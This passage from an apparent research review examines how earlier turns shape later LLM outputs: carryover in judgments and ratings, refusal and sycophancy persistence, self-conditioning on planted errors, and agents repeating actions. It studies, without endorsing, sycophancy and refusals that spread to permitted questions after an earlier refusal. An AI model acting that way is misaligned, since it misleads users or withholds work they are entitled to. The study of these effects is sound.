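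This may explain the conflicting results. A session usually contains different items of the same kind rather than near-copies, so contrast with the earlier items may affect the next verdict more than the tendency to repeat earlier verdicts. Yao and colleagues tested something close to this by having DeepSeek decide three clear cases itself before a borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the request 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials. This suggests contrast, but the 95% interval ran from 27 points less often to 5 points more often, so the difference could be due to chance.

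The study also shows why a repeat comparison matters. When the researchers asked for the same decisions again, with the same past cases, 14.7% of the answers changed. These were single answers to borderline requests, so they should vary more than the majorities of ten in Temkit's study.

### Ratings made alone, in sequence and together

Earlier answers can also change how a model uses a rating scale. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier answers visible, and all in one reply.

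Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a curve in which the strength of feeling is proportional to

amount^*ρ*

If *ρ* is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If *ρ* is close to 0, large and small sums get almost the same rating. The second row below uses this formula to compare the ratings for winning £10 and £1.

| | Alone | In sequence | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* for sums from £0.20 to £12 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
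| Rating for £10 ÷ rating for £1 | 1.4–1.6 | 2.2–3.6 | 7.4–9.5 |
| *ρ* for rises and falls in a share price | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

A model that rates £1 alone has no information about the £10 that will come later. When it can see its earlier ratings, it can leave room on the scale and keep the ratings in better proportion to the sums. This carryover changes the spacing between the ratings rather than moving them all in one direction, so it is neither simple assimilation nor simple contrast.

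Which method is better depends on whether the user needs to compare the items with one another or wants each judged on its own. The isolated ratings shouldn't be treated as the correct standard and the joint ratings as biased, since neither matches human feelings faithfully. The joint ratings form a nearly straight line, but people's feelings about money don't rise in exact proportion to the amount.

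When the models rated everything together, they also replied with a numbered list, which may have encouraged them to spread their ratings out. When they rated in sequence, they gave one answer per prompt, as in the isolated condition, so those results are better evidence that the earlier ratings mattered, although the prompts were longer. The sequential results also varied widely between repeated runs of the same model. In some runs, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the sums, while in others nearly every win got a similar rating whatever its size.

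## How one answer alters the next inside a model

Most experiments on series of verdicts compare histories that differ in many words. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) changed a single word and traced its effect through the model's internal calculations. Armstrong asked a model "Is chess a sport?" and wrote its reply for it, "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other. Both copies then continued with the same second question about chess, such as whether it is mainly a hobby. Because the copies differed only in that one word, neither length nor the choice of questions can explain a difference in the second answer.

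The study covered 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category and paired every question about an entity with each of the other five, in both orders, for 30 pairs per entity and 3,600 in total. The 22 models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them. In the main version, Armstrong used the *system prompt* (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

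### Measuring the effect

Armstrong calls the effect of the first answer on the second the *coupling*:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "No"

Suppose a model is asked whether chess is physically demanding, and the probability that it says "yes" is 73% if its previous answer was "Yes" and 50% if it was "No". The odds of "yes" are 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7, in the first case and 1 in the second. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 1 and 0, so the coupling, which is their difference, is about 1. A negative coupling would mean that a first "Yes" made a second "yes" less likely.

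The same coupling makes much less difference to a confident model. If the probability after "No" is already 99%, the log-odds are 4.6. A coupling of 1 raises them to 5.6, or a probability of 99.6%. In the 19 models trained to follow instructions, about two-thirds of the second answers were at least 99% certain when the second question was asked alone. Even so, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by an average of 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

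Coupling can be reasonable. For example, someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. The measure compares a first answer of "Yes" with a first answer of "No", without comparing either to the isolated baseline, so it doesn't show which first answer changed the second.

### The trace that an answer leaves

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in this space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of the numbers, and the value of that combination measures how far the model's state lies along the direction.

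Armstrong recorded the residual stream at the first answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No". The difference between the two recordings is that question's *commitment direction*. At the start of the calculation, this direction is the same for every question because it contains only the difference between the two words. Later layers combine the answer with the question, and the directions for different questions become less similar. Similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

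The more alike the directions of two questions were, the more a "Yes" to one tended to favour a "yes" to the other, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Similar wording explains part of this, but a correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong adjusted for the wording and for the model's state before it answered. The correlation was weaker for less certain second answers, which the earlier exchange could most easily change. Averaged over the instruction-trained models, it was 0.75 for second answers that were at least 99% certain and 0.53 for those below 90%.

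A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these directions, so Armstrong removed them by averaging over many questions to get one shared direction for each model, then setting every state's position along it to a typical value from ordinary text. In a toy model whose state is two numbers, the state might be (5, 2) after "Yes" and (−3, 2) after "No". If the first number is the position along the shared direction and its typical value is 1, both states become (1, 2), and later layers receive the same input after either answer.

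Removing the shared direction across a band of layers left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-trained models left 75% to 106%, so general damage to the calculation can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that most of the first answer's influence passes through the shared direction.

The direction affects more than how one answer alters the next. Removing it from the smallest Qwen3 model reversed 70% of the model's answers to questions asked alone, and removing it from Gemma 2 27B made that model far worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage to text prediction nearly disappeared when Armstrong left the input's first token, where many models hold unusually large values, unchanged. But two Qwen3 models still reversed at least a third of their answers to questions asked alone. In those models, the direction seems to carry a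 general leaning towards "yes" or "no" as well as a record of the previous answer. Armstrong treats removal as a tool for analysis and advises against using it in practice without testing it on the task.

### Why the same answer can push either way

Armstrong tested what determines whether one answer makes the same answer more or less likely next. He took conversations where the first answer was "No" and moved the model's state a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards "Yes". In some cases this made the second answer more likely to be "No". The table compares *base models*, trained only to predict text, with versions also trained to follow instructions.

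| Model | Questions where the push towards "Yes" favoured "no" | Pairs where a first "Yes" favoured "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 21% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-trained | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-trained | 14% | 52% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 96% | 12% |

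In all three families, instruction training made it more common for a first "Yes" to favour a second "no". The two instruction-trained versions of Qwen3 4B ended up very different despite sharing a base model. The strength of the trace left by the first question poorly predicted the coupling, so the sign of the coupling depends mainly on how the model uses that trace when it answers the second question. With only three families, we can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

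The system prompt can also reverse the effect of the first answer on the second. When Armstrong kept the questions and inserted answers the same but told the later release of Qwen3 4B to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which a first "Yes" favoured a second "yes" rose from 12% to 81%. *Attention heads* are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, and the ten that mattered most under the survey prompt now pushed the second answer the opposite way.

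That reversal was exceptional. Five other models used much the same heads with both prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the share rose only from 19% to 33%. But a finding that a model repeats its earlier answers, or swings away from them, may still hold for only one release and one prompt. This may partly explain why experiments on model verdicts disagree about the direction of carryover.

Inserting the first answer sometimes gives the model an answer it would almost never choose. Each question came first as often as it came second, so the model must also have been nearly certain of its answers to about two-thirds of the first questions when they were asked alone. In each of those pairs, one of the two conversations contains a very unlikely answer, such as "No" to "Is chess a game?" An answer that the model chose itself may have a different effect. Each pair also concerns a single entity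 and allows only one-word answers, so the results don't show how marking one essay affects the mark for the next. Armstrong switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

### Do refusals persist?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) let models write their own answers. They studied refusal, *sycophancy* (going along with the user at the expense of the truth) and *hallucination* (stating something false as fact), and argue that once one of these appears in a conversation, it tends to persist. Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B each went through 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of six datasets.

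The method, which they call History-Echoes, treats a conversation as a two-state *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. For refusals, the states are "refused" and "answered". The researchers counted how often each state followed itself and added the two shares:

persistence = P(refuse | just refused) + P(answer | just answered)

If the last reply makes no difference, the model refuses with the same probability *p* after a refusal as after an answer. The share of refusals followed by another refusal is then *p*, the share of answers followed by another answer is 1 − *p*, and the two add up to 1. On the SORRY-Bench dataset, these shares were 0.90 and 0.67, which add up to 1.57. The excess of 0.57 is the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal (90%) and the refusal rate after an answer (33%).

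The researchers also recorded each model's residual stream near the final layer, at the first token of each reply, and averaged it separately for refusals and for answers. The angle between the two averages measures how differently the model represents refusing and answering. They did the same for the other behaviours. The table gives averages over the three models, combining figures from the paper and from Simhi and colleagues' project page. In the "sorted" columns, similar questions were next to each other, while in the "shuffled" columns the order was random.

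| Behaviour and dataset | Persistence, sorted | Persistence, shuffled | Angle, sorted | Angle, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 52° | 53° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 42° | 41° |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 22° | 21° |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 25° | 26° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 11° | 10° |
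| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 11° | 11° |

In the sorted conversations, persistence and angle rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", by which they mean that a wide gap between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave the one it is in.

### What sorting alone would produce

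For the main results, the researchers followed each question in a conversation with the most similar one remaining. They did this to imitate a conversation that stays on one topic, but it also puts questions that should get the same response next to each other.

If a model with no memory of its earlier replies receives alternating runs of ten requests that it always refuses and ten that it always answers, nine of every ten refusals will be followed by another refusal, and nine of every ten answers by another answer. Its persistence is therefore 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, higher than anything in the table. Runs of ten refusals and three answers would give 9/10 + 2/3 = 1.57, the same as the SORRY-Bench result.

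Such runs are plausible. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, spread evenly over 44 categories of risk, so sorting by similarity could easily group the ten requests in a category together. Refusal also depends heavily on the topic. Models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. A memoryless model given one long block of each, with equal numbers of requests, would have a persistence of 1.28. Differences between requests within a topic could push the figure higher, especially if near-identical requests were adjacent. *SORRY-Bench* also includes 8,800 rewordings of its requests, but Simhi and colleagues don't say whether they used them.

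The paper doesn't include a baseline in which the model answers each question in isolation. With one, the researchers could have put the isolated answers in the same order and calculated their persistence, which would have shown how much sorting contributes. Even the first answer in each conversation wasn't isolated, because it followed a worked example, which for the refusal datasets was a refusal.

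Shuffling the requests lowered persistence to 1.09 and 1.04 on the two refusal datasets. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover fades when a conversation switches between topics. But shuffling also breaks up runs of similar requests, so persistence would fall towards 1 even in a model without carryover. Their tests with two alternating topics have the same problem. The shuffled results are more useful as an estimate of the carryover that remains in mixed conversations, because similar requests are no longer grouped together. On that reading, a refusal raised the chance of another by about 9 points on SORRY-Bench and 4 on Do-Not-Answer, though the SORRY-Bench figure varied considerably between models.

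Shuffling removed most of the persistence but barely changed the angles, which is also hard to reconcile with a trap. A simpler explanation for the wide angles of refusals is that they often open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", whereas a right and a wrong answer to a trivia question may both begin with a name. If the model also tends to apply clearly represented behaviours consistently to a whole topic, angle and persistence would rise together in sorted lists without any carryover.

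Simhi and colleagues also measured how far a model's internal state turned when the model switched between states, as a share of the full angle. They took an incomplete turn as a sign of carryover. The state turned 94% of the way on SORRY-Bench, even though persistence was high there, and only about half the way on TriviaQA, where persistence was low. Borderline questions might produce incomplete turns even without carryover, because they are where a model working through a sorted list is most likely to switch states.

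### Better evidence within the same study

In one test, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after different earlier replies. They used a smaller pool of questions so that many came up in several conversations. Persistence was 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the three-model averages, but they suggest that most of the apparent persistence came from the questions. Even these figures may partly reflect the earlier question rather than the model's reply to it, since refused requests usually differ from answered ones.

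Conversation history changed some answers. Llama gave mixed responses to 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions in sorted conversations and 8% in shuffled ones. On Do-Not-Answer, the figures were 16% and 17%. Chance variation is an unlikely explanation because the models always chose the most probable next token, which should give the same answer each time to a question asked alone. However, these counts don't show whether refusals led to more refusals.

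### Refusals compared with an isolated baseline

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the missing baseline for nine commercial models. Jordan wrote 60 questions that models often decline, each asking for one negative opinion about real institutions, such as which major airline has the worst safety culture. Jordan asked each model every question ten times in a new session. Jordan also asked the questions after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after an extreme request, which the model usually refused, on an unrelated topic. The extreme requests were for a complete ranking and a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed.

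The table shows how often each model gave the opinion. Jordan measured the isolated rate twice, and the table uses the second set of results, which differed from the first by about two points at most.

| Model | Alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 11% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 0% | 4% |
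| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 12% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 4% | 2% |

An earlier refusal made five models clearly less willing to answer and made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing. The changes in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 could be due to chance. Opus 5 may show a contrast effect, in which the extreme earlier request made the later question look modest.

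As the middle column shows, a harmless question also lowered the answer rate in every model, and for Haiku 4.5 it did so as much as a refusal. So on these questions, a drop after a refusal is not enough to show that the refusal itself carried over. Comparing the two columns also doesn't isolate the effect of refusing, because the harmless question and the refused request differed in topic.

Jordan also used questions from public test sets that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This time the earlier refused request came from the same category as the question. By our calculation from the published differences, an earlier refusal lowered the answer rate by about 6 to 28 percentage points in the five models with at least 30 such questions. An earlier harmless question changed it by at most about 5 points in either direction. Each model was asked each question only once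 per condition, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the contrast with harmless questions makes it more likely that refusals really carried over in this test. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because a model has more reason to doubt a request when the user's last one looked harmful.

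## A running sum with planted errors, and agents that repeat themselves

Mistakes may carry over from turn to turn in the same way as refusals. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. It uses a task so simple that most models do a single step almost perfectly. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If *alarm* is worth 88, *coach* −31 and *doubt* −64, the right replies are 88, 57 and −7. The prompt supplies all the knowledge the model needs and each new word determines the next step, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

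### How small errors add up

Long tasks can fail without any carryover. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of *t* perfect steps is

*p*ᵗ

With *p* = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 perfect steps | Steps until a perfect run has a 50% chance |
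|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model that fails on step 80 may therefore be just as reliable there as on step 1. To test whether reliability changes, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately. They marked a reply correct if it accurately added the new number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so each mistake lowered the score on only one turn. A model with constant accuracy would then score the same at every turn.

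The scores fell instead. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on its first step, but its chance of a perfect run dropped below one half within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. The models stayed almost perfect over long sessions that required only looking up or only adding, so they had not lost either ability. Failure to follow the answer format was a minor cause, affecting roughly a tenth of the samples. Qwen3 8B broke the format more often because it wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the space for the answer.

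### Planting errors in the history

The scores could be falling because the input gets longer or because mistakes accumulate in it. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier turns themselves, using totals in the usual format with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong totals rises must come from the errors, because the number of turns stays the same.

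Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy. Even after a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it was lower still when the history contained more wrong totals. Larger models lost much less accuracy from length alone. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, the largest models in this test, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But they still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

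Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning, with the wrong totals serving as examples of bad addition. After the ten spelling answers, the model could simply repeat a "yes". Here the wrong totals are all different numbers, so the model has no particular answer to copy and instead carries over a tendency to be wrong.

The result is unlikely to come from models noticing the planted errors and giving the true total, though the scoring rule would have counted such replies as wrong because they didn't follow from the previous one. These models answered without written reasoning, and in a separate test even the largest models of this kind couldn't reliably look up and add more than six words in one turn, so they could hardly have recalculated a total of 100 words.

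*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects within a single long answer. Changing the correctness of what a model had already written changed the correctness of what it wrote next, and greater length separately reduced correctness. Errors across the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten claims.

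The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They didn't compare these runs with ones where the errors had been removed, and an agent that can't do a task will also make one mistake after another.

### Does thinking solve the problem?

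Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not self-condition in the running-sum test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text in front of them. Another possible reason they give is that the software removes the models' earlier reasoning from the history, so they work on each turn afresh.

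The models' reasoning also never referred back to their earlier totals, so they were presumably adding up all the words again. In that case, the planted errors were irrelevant to their method, and the test doesn't show how they would cope with errors in material they needed to use.

Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Gemma 3 models still got worse as the error rate in earlier turns rose, although the comparison is less clean because the researchers also had to write the working for those turns. When they left that working out of the history, the models soon stopped showing any despite being told to, which is also carryover, but of a reply's format rather than its content.

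Telling the models to check the previous total before each answer helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the available space sooner, and performance then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a harder test. They showed the models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving the problem afresh. They chose problems that good open models solved only some of the time, and took the wrong solutions from those models. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

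| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small enough that chance could account for much of them, and GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed with one wrong solution in the input on a similar set from 2024. The open models' accuracy clearly fell. Correct solutions in the same place generally helped, so longer input is not the main reason for the drops. On an arithmetic puzzle where the structure of two solutions can be compared, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more when it was in the input than when it wasn't. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks.

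Qwen3 therefore ignored wrong totals when it could start again from the words, but it did not ignore a wrong solution to the same problem. The second case more closely resembles a user asking a model to try again.

Removing earlier reasoning from the history can also lower accuracy. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS 120B compute a cryptographic code through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers from each step to the next. On the main service they used, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it right. Another 71 runs, some of them abandoned during development, never produced one. If the model had got each step right 99% of the time, only 14% of runs would have succeeded. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning. Putting the same text in the visible replies didn't help, so the model seems to depend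 on its reasoning being in the usual place.

No published study seems to have repeated the planted-error test with the leading models of late 2026. The large models of 2025 already had little trouble with 100 turns of correct history, so a new test would need a longer or harder task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a demanding benchmark where models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still scored lower as the chain of events grew. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of a model's own errors from the difficulty of a longer chain.

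### An error that stays, and errors that multiply

A single mistake can spoil every later answer without making the model less reliable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) distinguished carried-over mistakes from a loss of reliability by scoring several parts of each reply. Qwen3 8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it gave the number of records so far, copied out a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead.

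Over 20 runs, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in copying and adding stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. It clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates, making about nine times as many of these errors per step after step 200 as before.

Much of that rise occurred because the later items were harder. A code can't reappear after a gap of 300 records until late in the series, so the hardest duplicates all came late. When the gap was only 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it marked new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with. Errors also rose in runs that had been free of mistakes until then, which is evidence against self-conditioning as the full explanation, though this comparison includes only a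 few errors.

Serval then planted one mistake by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. It still added one each time and would have had a perfect score under Sinha and colleagues' rule, so this isn't self-conditioning in the sense of a rising error rate. Continuing from the last number is also a reasonable way to count. When a program stated the true count before every new record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

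Irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in every run, while errors in copying and adding hardly changed. In a later test of 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, in 19 when Serval added neutral filler, and in none when an equally long reminder gave the true count. With only a single reminder, given after the first mistake, 5 of 15 runs never recovered. Giving reminders requires a reliable outside record of the count, and if that record exists, the model hardly needs to keep its own.

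### Agents that imitate their own moves

An agent's history contains its actions as well as its answers, and the agent may treat those actions as examples too. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call an agent's tendency to imitate its previous replies *conversational inertia*. They looked for it in the model's *attention*, the weights the model gives to all earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Tokens with higher weights contribute more information to the calculation.

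Wan and colleagues found that tokens in a new reply drew on tokens at about the same position in an earlier reply. The fifth token, for example, drew on tokens around the fifth position. On a grid with the new reply's tokens down the side and the earlier reply's along the top, the high attention weights formed a diagonal line. As the history grew, the model gave more of its attention to its own earlier replies, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same.

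This pattern doesn't prove that the agent copies its decisions. Agents usually reply in a fixed format, with a thought followed by an action, so matching parts would line up even if every action were new. Attention weights also show which tokens a model draws on, but not how those tokens affect its choice, just as gaze records couldn't show why chess players missed the faster mate. A direct test would block only the diagonal attention and count how often the agent repeated itself. Wan and colleagues say they have not established cause.

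Their maze experiment is better evidence because it changes the history. The agent always began at the same position, but with one of two invented sets of four earlier moves. One set led straight to that position (left, left, up, up), and the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Agents with the back-and-forth history did far worse over the next 60 steps. Even when the software showed the agent only its last six turns, so that the invented moves soon disappeared, an agent with that history reached the goal in only 2 of 64 attempts. By then it had presumably added back-and-forth moves of its own. The agent can also learn more about the maze from the direct route, so imitation may not account for the whole difference.

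### Full, sliding and cleared histories

If a long run of similar replies is the problem, shortening the history should help. Wan and colleagues compared several ways to shorten it in eight environments, including the maze, a simulated household, an online shop and puzzle games. A sliding history always contained the last six turns. A cleared history grew to about a dozen turns, was cut back to the latest turn, and then grew again. In another version, the model wrote a summary before each cut. The scores are averages over the eight environments, out of 100.

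| Model | Full history | Last six turns | Periodically cleared | Cleared, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The maze contributed a lot to Qwen3's result, because its score there rose from 39 with the full history to 83 with the cleared one. Without the maze, its three averages would be 56.6, 63.6 and 66.9, and their order would be the same.

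The full history is much longer than the others, so its low scores could come from length alone. The sliding and cleared histories are a fairer comparison, because both average about six turns. For Qwen3, the cleared history scored four points higher than the sliding one, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the regular fresh starts. The cleared history is sometimes longer than six turns, but the extra information probably doesn't explain the gain, because the score fell to 62.1 when they kept six turns at each cut instead of one. In the maze with the back-and-forth opening, clearing raised the success rate from 3.1% to 32.8%.

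Sinha and colleagues had found something similar with the running sum, where Gemma 3 12B did better the fewer recent turns it could see. That task suits a short history unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the list of words. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the history with dividing a long puzzle into separate steps, and found that dividing the puzzle improved reliability more.

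Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist inertia. At each point in a task, the model proposed one action after seeing a long history and another after seeing only the last six turns. Where the two differed, training taught it to prefer the second. The method assumes that the shorter history usually gives the better action, so nobody had to judge which was better. The training raised Qwen3's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with a cleared history and from 54.4 to 59.0 with a full one. Llama gained only 0.6 points with a cleared history and lost 0.4 with a full one. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that a model with a short context can act as its own teacher.

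Training reduced Qwen3's diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger drop than in its attention to earlier replies overall. This fits the theory, but the training could have improved the agent in other ways and changed its attention as a by-product. The models in these experiments are small or old by late-2026 standards, and Qwen3 ran with thinking turned off, so the benefit may be a different size in current agents.

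### When clearing the history backfires

An agent searching a house for a mug needs to remember which cupboards it has opened. GPT-4o mini scored higher with its full history than with a cleared one, both in the simulated household (62.0 against 54.5) and in the online shop (45.5 against 39.8). In difficult web research, another model scored 29.3% when the software kept six turns each time it cut the history and 25.0% when it kept none, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. When the research agent had only summaries after each cut, it answered before the deadline in 64% of cases, compared with 29% without summaries, but only 37% of those early answers were right, compared with 56% without summaries.

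Losing the record of earlier calls can even cause repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents repeated a tool call and got back a result they already had. Qwen3 8B did this at least once in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the software summarised older turns. Three Gemini models also repeated themselves more with summaries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate nearly tripled. To isolate the cause, the researchers removed only the record of the last call from 300 histories. Qwen3 then immediately made the same call again in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% with the record intact.

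Here the history prevented repetition, but in *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) the history caused it. Gumaan tested six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and gave each a history containing a failed tool call and its error message. The models had four possible actions, and their average probability of choosing the failed call rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mainly copying the text of the call they had just read.

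The two results are compatible. Gumaan wrote the failed calls, and the models would rarely have chosen them, so seeing one could easily make a model more likely to choose it. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3 had chosen the failed call itself, so deleting the record of it put the model back in almost the same position, and it made the same choice again. When Gumaan let the small models act freely, deleting failed attempts likewise multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. Qwen3's larger size may also have helped it use the record.

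Gumaan's most successful change to the history replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong. This removed 76% of the added tendency to repeat the call, while an instruction not to repeat it did not reduce that tendency at all. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop. The share of tasks with a repeated call fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of this model's repetition therefore seems to have been a sign that it was stuck rather than the reason it failed.

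## Accuracy lost late in a conversation: unrelated questions and tasks given in pieces

A model can also score badly late in a conversation that contains no earlier mistakes. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The models answered each question alone and after up to 64,000 tokens of other exam questions with their answers. Gemini Flash got 47.6% of the questions right when asked each one alone, but 12.8% after the longest run of questions on subjects such as history and law.

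This relative drop of 73% is the largest in the study, but a loss of scientific knowledge can't fully explain it. Every question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 12.8%, probably because the marking program couldn't read many of its replies. Even if all the readable answers were guesses, only about half of the replies (12.8 ÷ 25) could have been readable.

In that test, the instructions, including the required answer format, appeared only at the start of the conversation. When the researchers repeated them just before the science question, Gemini Flash scored 43.8%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no history and with 64,000 tokens of history. In the last column, the history was ordinary chat, and the instructions came just before the question.

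| Model | No history | Exam questions, instructions at start | Exam questions, instructions repeated | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 19.0 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 12.8 | 43.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 46.0 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 20.5 | 41.6 | 39.2 |
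| Average | 46.2 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 41.5 |

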